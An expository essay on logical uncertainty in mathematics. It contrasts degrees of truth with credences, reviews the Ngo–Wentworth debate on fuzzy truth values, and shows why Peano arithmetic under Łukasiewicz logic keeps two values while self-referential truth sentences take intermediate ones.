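# Degrees of truth and degrees of belief in bounded mathematical reasoning

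## Why would a bounded reasoner want more than “proved” or “not proved”?

Mathematicians call a statement a theorem if it has a proof, false if its negation has a proof, and a conjecture otherwise, however strong the evidence for it. A *bounded reasoner*, meaning a person or program with limited time and memory that cannot draw every consequence of what it accepts, often has to act before a statement has been proved or disproved. An engineer, for example, may have to choose a cipher whose security depends on a conjecture about how hard some computation is. One suggestion is to replace the yes-or-no question “is there a proof?” with a number from 0 to 1. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed this idea in quite different ways. Depending on the proposal, the number represents how true the statement is, how confident the reasoner should be in it, or how much work a proof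 would take.

A chess player may know the rules and the position of every piece and still not know whether White can force a win. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing reasoners smaller than the world they reason about, calls this *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs rather than about the world. Classical probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes *logical omniscience*, certainty about every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

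### Sentences, proofs and models

A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language with no free variables, so that it is true or false in any given structure. “Every number is even or odd” is a sentence. “x is even” is not, because nothing fixes x. A *theory* consists of some sentences that serve as axioms, together with everything that follows from them. A toy theory might have the single axiom “there are at least two things”. A far richer one is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA, the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, addition and multiplication, and a symbol S for “the next number after”. The axioms are as follows:

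- Zero comes after no number: S(x) ≠ 0.
- Different numbers have different successors: if S(x) = S(y), then x = y.
- Addition obeys x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y).
- Multiplication obeys x · 0 = 0 and x · S(y) = (x · y) + x.
- Induction holds for every property that the language can express: if 0 has the property, and S(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

A *proof* is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of inference. The last line is the theorem. In PA, the number 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 uses the second addition rule to get S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), then the first to replace S(0) + 0 with S(0), which gives S(S(0)). No step requires judgment, so a computer can check the proof.

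A sentence is *provable* if the theory proves it, *refutable* if the theory proves its negation, and *undecidable* if the theory does neither. PA proves 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 1 ≠ 3, so 1 + 1 = 2 is provable and 1 + 1 = 3 is refutable. The toy theory leaves “there are exactly three things” undecidable, as its models show. A *model* of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. Two coins on a table form a model of the toy theory, and so do three. The sentence is false of the two coins and true of the three, so neither it nor its negation can follow from the axiom. The logician Kurt Gödel published a theorem in 1930 showing that a theory of this kind proves exactly those sentences that are true in all its models. A sentence is therefore undecidable when it is true in some models and false in others.

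The *standard model* of PA is the natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication. PA also has other models, which contain all the natural numbers plus elements larger than all of them. When mathematicians call a sentence of arithmetic true without qualification, they mean that it is true in the standard model.

### Two reasons why a proof may be missing

In some cases no proof exists. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that if a theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then some sentence can be neither proved nor disproved in it. Adding axioms does not change this, because the theorem also applies to the extended theory as long as it stays consistent and a program can still list its axioms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018) remarked in the comments to *Incompleteness ex machina* that anyone who wanted to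 settle every arithmetical question would have to keep adding axioms forever.

PA's own consistency is an example. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a natural number can encode it, and the language of PA can therefore express claims about PA proofs. One such claim is the sentence “no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1”. Given that PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, this sentence is true, but PA neither proves nor refutes it. Levine (2026) explains this encoding and its consequences in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians outside the field.

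In other cases a proof exists but would take too much computation to find. The entry on logical uncertainty at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰. A program that computes pi digit by digit would reach the answer after finitely many steps, and PA can describe every step of the run. PA therefore either proves or refutes “the googolth digit of pi is odd”, and a complete record of the run would serve as the proof. Nobody can produce that record. A machine that computed 10¹⁸ digits a second would need 10⁸² seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Some methods skip the earlier digits, but the running time of the well-known ones also grows at least about as fast as the position of the digit, so they would also take too long. There may be a much shorter proof that nobody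 has thought of.

A reasoner that has spent a week searching for a proof without finding one cannot, in general, tell which of these situations it is in. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether a proof exists. So no program can calculate, for every sentence, how long a search must run before its failure shows that no proof exists.

### What a search with a budget returns

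Suppose the reasoner has k steps to search for a PA proof of a sentence φ or of its negation. It returns “proved” if it finds a proof of φ, “refuted” if it finds a proof of the negation, and no verdict otherwise. Increasing k can produce a verdict where there was none, but as long as PA is consistent, it never changes “proved” to “refuted” or vice versa.

A limit on the number of steps a reasoner can take is different from a limit on the length of a proof. Levine writes □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of length at most k", but even a short proof can be very hard to find. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10⁶⁵ strings of fifty symbols, so a reasoner that tried them blindly could miss a proof that fits on one line. Cleverer search does much better, but for a hard sentence it still usually finds neither a proof nor a disproof.

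The trouble with "not proved" is that it covers so many different cases. PA settles all five sentences below, but no known feasible search settles more than the first two. The confidences in the last column come from treating the digits of pi as random draws, which fits the digits computed so far.

| Sentence | Result of a feasible search | Reasonable confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | proved | 1 |
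| 1 + 1 = 3 | refuted | 0 |
| The googolth digit of pi is odd | silence | 0.5 |
| The googolth digit of pi is 7 | silence | 0.1 |
| At least one of the twenty digits from the googolth onwards is odd | silence | about 0.999999 |

Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if a certain sentence is true. The expected loss is 10 cents if the sentence is “the googolth digit is odd”, while the expected gain is almost 40 cents if it is the sentence about twenty digits. A reasoner whose rule depends only on the result of the search has to buy both tickets or neither. Counting every unproved sentence as false doesn't help, because the reasoner would then reject both “the digit is odd” and “the digit is even”, although one of them must be true.

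Levine reaches the same difficulty by considering programs that cooperate with another program only if they find a proof that it will cooperate in return. He writes that such programs make “a binary distinction” between proving the required statement within the budget and not proving it. But an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available. Levine asks how the agent should assign “something like probabilities” to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. He is right to say “something like”, because it is far from obvious that ordinary probabilities will work.

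### Mathematicians already speak in degrees

In the same comment thread of December 2018, Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at about 98%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It matters to bounded reasoners because one such problem is whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols, since anyone who has such a proof can check it quickly. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, finding short proofs would be routine.

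Aaronson was surer still that e + π is irrational, which nobody had proved at the time. He first gave 99.99999%. A commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, thought this too high and suggested perhaps 99%. Aaronson replied that at most one of the numbers e + π, e + 2π, e + 3π and so on can be rational, since the difference between any two of them is a whole multiple of π, which is irrational. There is no apparent reason for e + π to be the exception. This argument supports the conjecture without proving it. Zelinsky granted that it raised his confidence but was unsure by how much. Aaronson came down to 99.99%, because he would expect to get at least one of 10,000 equally obvious questions wrong. That multiplied his stated chance of error by a thousand in a short exchange, so the digits after the decimal point deserve little weight. He remained surer of this conjecture than of the other, though a proof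 search would have returned nothing for either.

Such figures also change with evidence that doesn't settle the question. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow certain searches must be. He raised it to 96% when they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he firmly believed P ≠ NP and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

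The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, used to be the literature's stock example of a well-supported but unproved statement. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's Claude system, written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to work out how to understand the proof, as the Clay Mathematics Institute noted in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The result surprised few mathematicians, who had widely assumed it for decades, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just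 solved math's most famous problem*. But within the same few months the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which complexity theorists had built many conditional results, turned out to be false, and a reasoner who had rounded its confidence in that hypothesis up to certainty would have been wrong.

Before Alpöge's proof was certified, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that it was correct at 98 to 99 percent, according to the news report *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He cautioned that the checkers also had to establish that the code proved the intended hypothesis. The complete text of the proof was already public. Much of what Maynard didn't yet know was the result of a finite computation, as with the digit of pi, though this one took about a day.

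It still isn't safe to assign a sentence a probability of 0.5 and carry on reasoning as before. The Alignment Forum entry gives an example using the claims "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and "the googolth digit of pi is even". One of them is logically false, and a logical falsehood implies everything, including "I will win a billion dollars if I take this bet". A reasoner who gives the false claim a probability of 0.5, and then works out what would happen if it were true, must value the bet at 500 million dollars or more. A coin toss doesn't cause this problem because either outcome is logically consistent, but only one parity is consistent for the digit. A reasoner who wants to use the 0.5 therefore needs a principled way to stop before reaching the contradiction, or a different account of what the number measures.

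## What would a number between 0 and 1 say about a mathematical statement?

If someone assigns 0.5 to "the googolth digit of pi is odd", the number could describe the statement, the person thinking about it, or the work of proving it. These are different quantities, and whether 0.5 is correct depends on different facts for each.

A *degree of truth* is a property of the statement itself and does not depend on what anyone believes. Fuzzy logic is the best-known theory of such degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that 0 stands for total falsity, 1 for total truth and the numbers between them for partial truth. The theory's usual examples are vague statements such as "Carles is tall". Suppose Carles is 1.78 metres tall and everyone knows it. Someone might still call the statement 0.6 true, and measuring him again would not change that. The number is correct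 if it fits his height and the meaning of "tall".

Dubois, Godo and Prade (2014), in *Weighted Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, follow Bruno de Finetti in treating the number of possible truth values as a convention, chosen by whoever sets up the language. Arithmetic usually uses two. The sentence "the googolth digit of pi is even" therefore has degree of truth 1 or 0, although nobody knows which. The same is true of undecidable sentences. For example, the sentence that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic is true, so its degree of truth is 1.

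A *credence* is a reasoner's degree of belief that a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes it as a relation between a number, an agent at a particular time, and the thing believed, so the number may differ between agents or change over time. For example, the thousandth digit of pi after the decimal point is 9. Someone who has looked it up should be almost certain that it is odd, while someone who hasn't can reasonably have a credence of 0.5.

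It is harder to say what makes a credence correct, because 0.5 matches neither truth nor falsity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* sets out one approach, which measures how good it is to hold given credences in a given state of the world. A common measure assigns a penalty of (1 − x)² to a credence of x in a true statement and x² to a credence of x in a false one. Suppose a reasoner considers whether each of many distant digits of pi is 7. If one in ten of them is, a credence of 0.1 every time gives an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The average penalty is 0.1 for a credence of 0 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, and no other fixed credence does as well as 0.1. A reasoner who could compute the digits would answer 0 or 1 and incur no penalty, so 0.1 is the right number only for someone who cannot tell these digits apart.

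*Difficulty of proof* is a relation between a statement and a proof system. For instance, one could assign 1/n to a sentence whose shortest PA proof has n symbols, and 0 to a sentence with no PA proof. This number depends on the axioms but not on anyone's opinion. Adding the sentence to PA as an axiom gives it a one-line proof but doesn't change whether it is true.

Being hard to prove also doesn't make a statement doubtful. Nobody knows a feasible way to prove that at least one of the twenty digits from the googolth onwards is odd, but at least one almost certainly is. And because a consistent theory never proves both a sentence and its negation, at least one of the two always gets 0 on this scale, even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

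### Why credences are not truth-functional

A rule is *truth-functional* if it computes the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts alone. Classical logic has such rules. For example, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true. The rules of mainstream fuzzy logic are also truth-functional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its original rules take the smaller of two values for "and", the larger for "or", and 1 minus the statement's value for "not". Logicians have since studied other rules for "and". One multiplies the two values, and another, from Łukasiewicz logic, adds them and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0.

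Let A be the sentence "the googolth digit of pi is odd", and suppose a reasoner gives A a credence of 0.5, and therefore gives not-A 0.5 too. A truth-functional rule for "and" calculates the value of a conjunction from the values of its two parts alone. Those values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both "A and A" and "A and not-A", so the rule must give both conjunctions the same value. No such rule can give the right credence to both, because "A and A" makes the same claim as A and should get 0.5, while "A and not-A" is a contradiction and should get 0.

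| Rule for "and" | "A and A" | "A and not-A" |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| Credence | 0.5 | 0 |

The problem also arises with statements that don't contradict each other. Let B be the statement that the googolth digit is on a certain list of five digits. B gets a credence of 0.5 whichever five are listed. If the list is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, then "A and B" also gets 0.5. Replacing the 9 with a 0 lowers it to 0.4, and each further swap of an odd digit for an even one lowers it by another 0.1, until the list has only even digits and "A and B" gets 0. So when two statements each have a credence of 0.5, their conjunction can have any of these values. The smaller-value rule always gives the top of the range, and the Łukasiewicz rule always gives the bottom. The product rule is right when the statements are unrelated, as with "the googolth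 digit is odd" and "the next digit is odd".

Dubois and colleagues cite a general result that no measure of uncertainty can be truth-functional for all the connectives without becoming trivial. Probability is truth-functional only for "not". To find the probability of a compound formed with any other connective, we give each possible case a weight and add up the weights of the cases in which the compound is true. Here there are ten cases, one for each digit, and each has a weight of 0.1. "A and A" is true in five of them, and "A and not-A" is true in none.

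The argument assumes that the reasoner can recognise "A and not-A" as a contradiction, which is a modest assumption because the sentence's form shows it. A bounded reasoner can easily fail to notice that a formula several pages long is contradictory, and can hardly be blamed for giving it a positive credence. But one recognised contradiction of the form "A and not-A" is enough to rule out a truth-functional rule for credences.

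Logicians have often confused degrees of truth with degrees of belief. Dubois and colleagues trace the confusion back to Jan Łukasiewicz, a pioneer of many-valued logic, who took "possible" as a third truth value. Stephen Kleene later suggested that a third value could mean "unknown". But "unknown" is an alternative to "known to be true" and "known to be false", not to "true" and "false". If A is unknown, so is not-A, and "A or not-A" is then also unknown under Kleene's truth tables. Yet we know that the digit is odd or not odd, even if we don't know which.

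Philosophers and linguists still dispute whether degrees of truth should be truth-functional. If Carles is a borderline case, the smaller-value rule makes "Carles is tall and Carles is not tall" half true, and many of them have found results like this incompatible with the way people talk. *Undead argument* (Smith 2017) traces the objection from Kit Fine and Hans Kamp in the 1970s to the present and tries to rebut it. A defender of fuzzy logic can at least say that a borderline man is tall in a way and not tall in a way. That defence doesn't work for the claim that a digit is odd, because no digit is a borderline case of being odd.

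### Belief as expected truth

Nicholas J. J. Smith, the philosopher who wrote that defence, argues in his book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that any accurate theory of vagueness needs sentences that are truer than the false ones but less true than the true ones. He also gives a unified account of degrees of truth, degrees of belief and subjective probability. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe 2016) quotes the account's central claim that "degree of belief is expected truth-value".

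An expected value is an average weighted by probability. Suppose a reasoner thinks it equally likely that Carles is 1.70 metres or 1.90 metres tall, and that "Carles is tall" would be 0.2 true in the first case and wholly true in the second. The expected degree of truth is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and on Smith's view this is how strongly the reasoner should believe the statement. In general, if case w has probability p(w), and a statement S has degree of truth v(S, w) in that case, then

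credence in S = the sum, over all cases w, of p(w) × v(S, w).

If S can only be wholly true or wholly false, every v(S, w) is 1 or 0. The cases in which S is false contribute nothing, so the sum is the total probability of the cases in which S is true, which is the ordinary probability of S. For the googolth digit, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the credence is one half even though the sentence is not half true in any case.

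The formula also explains how truth can be truth-functional when credence is not. In every case, either A or not-A has the value 0, so the smaller-value rule gives "A and not-A" the value 0, and its average is 0. A reasoner who knows that Carles is exactly half tall has only one case to consider. In that case "tall and not tall" has the value 0.5, so its expected value is 0.5. Both reasoners put 0.5 on the simple statement, but only the second knows all the facts. The second reasoner's credences also break the laws of probability, because the larger-value rule gives "Carles is tall or Carles is not tall" 0.5, and a probability function has to give every logical truth 1.

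Keefe argues that Smith's account fails and that degree theories of vagueness do not help explain degrees of belief. She holds that the meaning of a sentence need not be connected to a state of mind in a simple or uniform way. People might respond to borderline cases in several ways, and no single formula is guaranteed to cover them all. This objection is serious for vague statements but matters much less in arithmetic, because when every sentence is wholly true or wholly false, Smith's formula adds nothing to probability theory.

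The harder question for a bounded reasoner is which cases to include in the sum. Both heights were possible in the sum for Carles, but in the sum for the googolth digit, only one of the ten cases, the actual digit, is consistent with the axioms of PA. If a reasoner kept only the consistent cases, the expected truth value of A would be its actual truth value, 0 or 1, and the reasoner would again have to be logically omniscient. The 0.5 appears only if the sum includes impossible cases that the reasoner has not been able to exclude, and Smith's formula gives no rule for choosing or weighting them.

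### The debate over "Why I'm not a Bayesian"

Bayesians hold that an ideal reasoner gives each proposition a credence, keeps the credences consistent with the laws of probability, and updates them on new evidence by Bayes' rule. Critics have usually attacked these rules. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo instead attacks the assumption that propositions are either true or false, and argues that people need truth values in between.

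Ngo starts with vague words such as "large", which fit some things better than others. Statements can also be approximate. "The shop is 500 metres away" is probably true roughly speaking and false to the millimetre. Context matters too. Someone asked whether there is water in the refrigerator could answer yes because there is water in the cells of an eggplant. Finally, some sentences are closer to nonsense than others. Ngo concedes that one scale from 0 to 1 may be too simple for all this, and that he cannot say what it means for a claim to be 70% true rather than 60% true.

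More broadly, Ngo criticizes the habit of reasoning in single propositions. He argues that science mostly builds models, which can be nearer to the truth or further from it. Newton's mechanics is not fully true, but it is closer to the truth than Aristotle's. Ngo looks to logical induction for a way to measure this closeness. In this method, a market of computer programs, called traders, sets prices on unproved sentences. He suggests that the money a trader earns might measure how true the trader is.

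The most popular reply came from John Wentworth, who writes on LessWrong as johnswentworth. He agreed that Ngo had found real problems but thought intermediate truth values were a step in the wrong direction. "Large" has several interpretations, and a single number leaves out the interesting question of how people choose between them. For the shop, the useful quantity is the size of the error, which is measured in metres, not in what Wentworth called "units of truthiness". He proposed treating the intended meaning as another unknown, with probabilities over the possible meanings.

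Ngo answered that sometimes there is no intended meaning to discover. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years, but has never considered whether "extinct" covers people who have uploaded their minds to computers, or whose descendants have engineered themselves into a new species. Then no fact about the friend settles whether the word covers these cases. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian can remain uncertain about a quantity even after learning every physical fact. In a simple model of a gas, for example, knowing the speeds of all the particles still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature.

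In a later review of his own essay, Ngo objected that this treats vagueness as a kind of uncertainty, although only uncertainty follows the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of at least 0.8, to reflect how loosely people use the word. Every point on a sphere's surface is by definition equally far from its centre, so he would also have to give at least 0.8 to the claim that this is true of the Earth, which is plainly false because of mountains. But the example uses "sphere" in two senses. The definition applies to exact spheres, and the credence that the Earth is an exact sphere should be about 0. If "sphere" means "roughly a sphere", the conclusion about equal distances doesn't follow. Ngo is still right that "how round is it?" and "how likely is it to be round?" are different questions, but that difference supports Wentworth's demand for a more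 exact statement as much as it supports degrees of truth.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, defended intermediate values on different grounds. Like Ngo, he offered fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction rather than the final answer. His argument concerns reasoners who can discuss the truth of their own statements in the same language they use to make them. Such a language contains sentences like "this sentence is false", which cannot consistently be either true or false but can have the value ½. Wentworth accepted that self-reference calls for fuzzy truth values "in some sense", but expected that for Ngo's purposes the result would look basically Bayesian. Demski agreed.

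Ngo's promised follow-up on how to define degrees of truth was *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*. In it, he withdraws his earlier criticism that logical induction is too concerned with propositions. He now argues that its traders resemble scientific theories because each can specialise in a few predictions, and that their wealth is something like a degree of truth.

He also explains why the match is poor. If a mostly true theory with 100 units of wealth divides it among ten slight variants of itself, all ten are still mostly true, but each has only 10 units. A trader may also grow rich by betting against the consensus while being wrong more often than the traders who follow it. Others may profit by noticing that "A or B" is selling for less than A, without assessing either statement. A commenter on the follow-up added that the starting budgets in the published construction are largely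 arbitrary. Ngo leaves the measure undefined, and even a successful definition would assign degrees of truth to traders rather than to sentences, whose market prices are credences.

### What carries over to exact sentences

Most of Ngo's reasons don't apply to the language of PA. "Odd" has a sharp boundary, and the grammar rules out nonsense before its truth comes into question. Context matters only until someone fixes the interpretation. For instance, someone has to decide whether the 3 before the decimal point counts as the first digit of pi, but after that the googolth digit is fully determined.

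Wentworth's answer works without difficulty for approximations, which are common in mathematics. "Pi equals 3.14" is false, but "pi differs from 3.14 by less than 0.002" is true. The second sentence keeps everything that was right about the first, and it needs no intermediate truth value because it states the tolerance.

Ngo's point about models is stronger. The model behind the 0.5 treats the digits of pi as random draws, which is strictly false but useful. Such models can also be improved. In the comments on Ngo's essay, a reader called Kaarel describes estimating how often n and n + 2 are both prime. A crude model treats divisibility of n and divisibility of n + 2 as independent. For the prime 3, it gives a chance of ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3. The right figure is ⅓, because neither is a multiple of 3 only when n leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. It makes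 sense to call the corrected model closer to the truth. But the number of these prime pairs below a million is a definite whole number whichever model we use, and any sentence that gives a value for it is either true or false.

Demski's argument applies most directly to mathematics, because sentences of arithmetic can encode claims about other sentences of arithmetic. But it doesn't show that ordinary mathematical sentences are partly true. Alfred Tarski proved that the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so the paradox arises only if someone adds a new word meaning "true" and lets it apply to sentences that contain it. Demski's view is close to that of the philosopher Hartry Field, who treats "true" as a vague word, much like "bald". On this view, vagueness enters mathematics only through that word. "The googolth digit of pi is odd" does not contain it, so its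 degree of truth would still be 0 or 1.

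## Can arithmetic use a logic with degrees of truth?

Classical logic allows only two truth values, but a defender of degrees of truth could suggest changing the logic. The best-studied candidate is *Łukasiewicz logic*, whose truth values are the real numbers from 0 to 1. Logicians have worked out what happens when Peano arithmetic uses this logic, and the answer depends on whether the language contains a word for "true".

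### The rules of Łukasiewicz logic

Jan Łukasiewicz introduced his third truth value for statements about an undecided future, which he thought were not yet true or false. Peter Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, shows that most of Łukasiewicz's rule for "if" follows naturally from this idea. The exception is when A and B are both undecided. Łukasiewicz made "if A then B" true in this case, although one would expect it to be undecided, which makes "if A then A" always true. When the three values are written as 0, ½ and 1, his rules become formulas that also work for the other numbers between 0 and 1. In the table, a and b are the values of A and B.

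| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| if A then B | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| A and B (weak) | min(a, b) |
| A or B (weak) | max(a, b) |
| A and B (strong) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B (strong) | min(1, a + b) |
| every x has P | infimum of the values of P(0), P(1), P(2), … |
| some x has P | supremum of the values of P(0), P(1), P(2), … |

The implication "if A, then B" is wholly true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise its value is 1 minus the difference between the values of A and B. The *infimum* of a set of numbers is the greatest number that is less than or equal to all of them. For example, the infimum of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on is 0, although none of these numbers is 0. The *supremum* is the least number that is greater than or equal to all of them.

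Suppose "Carles is tall" has the value 0.8, "Chris is rich" has 0.7 and "Petr is young" has 0.4. With the strong "and", "Carles is tall and Chris is rich" has the value 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so "if Carles is tall and Chris is rich, then Petr is young" has the value 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With the weak "and", the "if" part has the value 0.7, so the whole sentence has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Joining a partly true statement to itself with the strong "and" gives a lower value than the statement has alone. If A has the value 0.9, "A and A" has 0.8, and ten copies of A joined this way have the value 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates this by noting that using a partly true premise twice may lead to a different degree of truth from using it once.

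For the same reason, Łukasiewicz logic lacks the classical rule of *contraction*, which lets us infer "if A then B" from "if A then if A then B". Suppose A has the value ½ and B has the value 0. Then "if A then B" has the value ½, and the longer sentence has the value min(1, 1 − ½ + ½) = 1. Contraction would therefore lead from a wholly true premise to a half-true conclusion.

### Plain arithmetic keeps two values

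When A and B have only the values 0 and 1, every formula in the table agrees with classical logic, and the strong and weak versions of "and" and "or" coincide. It follows that all sentences of plain arithmetic have the value 0 or 1, provided that every equation between particular numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, does. The proof is an induction on the number of logical symbols in the sentence, counting both connectives and quantifiers:

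- A sentence with no logical symbols is an equation between particular numbers, so its value is 0 or 1 by assumption.
- Suppose every sentence with at most n logical symbols has the value 0 or 1, and take a sentence with n + 1. If it is "not A", its value is 1 − 0 or 1 − 1. If it is "if A then B", its value is 0 when a is 1 and b is 0, and 1 in the other three cases. The formulas for "and" and "or" also turn 0s and 1s into 0s and 1s.
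- If the sentence is "every x has P", then P(0), P(1) and so on each have at most n logical symbols. Their values are therefore 0s and 1s, and the infimum is 1 if they are all 1 and 0 otherwise. For "some x has P", the supremum is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

"The googolth digit of pi is odd" abbreviates a long sentence of this kind, so its truth value in Łukasiewicz logic is 0 or 1. The 0.5 in the earlier examples was a credence. Credences are not truth-functional, so no other choice of formulas would have produced it either.

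The axioms of PA rule out intermediate values for equations between ordinary numbers, so the proof does not beg the question against a believer in degrees of truth. Suppose only that the axioms and the usual laws of identity have the value 1. The axiom that zero is not the successor of any number then gives "2 = 0" the value 0. The axiom that different numbers have different successors implies that "5 = 3" cannot be truer than "4 = 2", which cannot be truer than "3 = 1", which cannot be truer than "2 = 0". So "5 = 3" also has the value 0. The same argument works for any two different numbers, and the rules for addition and multiplication reduce every other equation to this case.

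Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved more generally that Peano arithmetic in this logic collapses into classical Peano arithmetic. Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, explain that the induction axioms have to become a rule of inference, because the logic lacks contraction, but that the theorems are then the same as the classical ones. These theorems include "A or not A", with the weak "or", for every arithmetical sentence A. If A has value a, the value of "A or not A" is the larger of a and 1 − a. Theorems must have value 1, so a must be 0 or 1, even when A is undecidable.

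A bounded reasoner who adopts Łukasiewicz logic for plain arithmetic therefore gains nothing. The values are no easier to find, because the reasoner would need the values of infinitely many other sentences to get the value of "every x has P" from the table.

### A language that can discuss its own truth

Intermediate values require new vocabulary, such as a predicate for truth, which produces them even when everything else in the language is exact.

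Numbers can encode sentences just as they encode proofs. *Tarski's undefinability theorem* states that no formula in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly those numbers that encode its true sentences. The proof uses the *diagonal lemma*, which comes from Gödel's work. For every property P that the language can express, the lemma provides a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "the number that encodes S has P". If the language could express truth, it could also express untruth, and the lemma would provide a sentence, called the Liar, that is equivalent to the claim that it is itself untrue. The Liar would then be true if and only if it were untrue, which is a contradiction, so the language cannot express truth.

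Tarski concluded that defining truth for one language takes a richer language. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself. English seems to work differently, because people apply the word "true" to any English sentence, including those that contain it. A formal theory that works like English would need a predicate T obeying the *T-schema*: for every sentence A, "T(A) if and only if A", where T(A) is short for "the number that encodes A has T". Classical logic makes such a theory inconsistent. In Łukasiewicz logic, an "if and only if" sentence has the value 1 exactly when its two sides have equal values, so the T-schema requires only that T(A) and A have the same value.

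We can now find the value v of a self-referential sentence by solving an equation:

| Sentence | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| This sentence is not true. | v = 1 − v | ½ |
| If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1. | v = min(1, 1 − v) | ½ |
| It is not the case that this sentence is true or this sentence is true (strong "or"). | v = 1 − min(1, 2v) | ⅓ |
| This sentence is true. | v = v | any value |

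The second sentence is a version of a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942. In classical logic it yields a proof of 0 = 1, or of any other sentence substituted for 0 = 1. The derivation depends on contraction, as Smith explains, so it fails in Łukasiewicz logic.

The third sentence is a *strengthened Liar*. If v were greater than ½, the minimum would be 1 and v would have to be 0, which is impossible. So v is at most ½, the equation becomes v = 1 − 2v, and v is ⅓. A logic whose only values are 0, ½ and 1 can give the ordinary Liar a value but not this one. Joining n copies instead of two changes the solution to 1/(n + 1), so no finite set of values contains the solution for every n. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, describes a similar series of longer Curry sentences that rules out every finite-valued version of Łukasiewicz logic.

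With infinitely many truth values, any finite set of such sentences has a solution, as long as the sentences use only the connectives and refer only to one another. A guess at the values of k sentences is a list of k numbers from 0 to 1, or a point in a k-dimensional cube. The formulas in the first table calculate what value each sentence should have if the guess is right, which gives another point in the cube. The guess is consistent if the two points are the same. Because the formulas use only addition, subtraction, minimum and maximum, a small change in the guess makes only a small change in the result, so the calculation is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was, so at least one guess is consistent.

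For one sentence, we can plot the calculated value against the guessed value. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the calculated value can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the calculated value can't be above 1. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a solution.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that the solution is unique or informative. The LessWrong user Warrigal recommended this treatment of the paradoxes in *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic*, and a commenter asked whether almost every sentence might end up with the value ½. Warrigal conceded that giving ½ to everything always works if the only operations are 1 − a, minimum and maximum, and no sentence has a value fixed independently of the others. The commenter compared this to a familiar trick in optimization, replacing yes-or-no choices with fractions. The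 easier problem often has a solution that is largely halves and gives almost no information about the original choices.

### Why no predicate can pick out exactly 1

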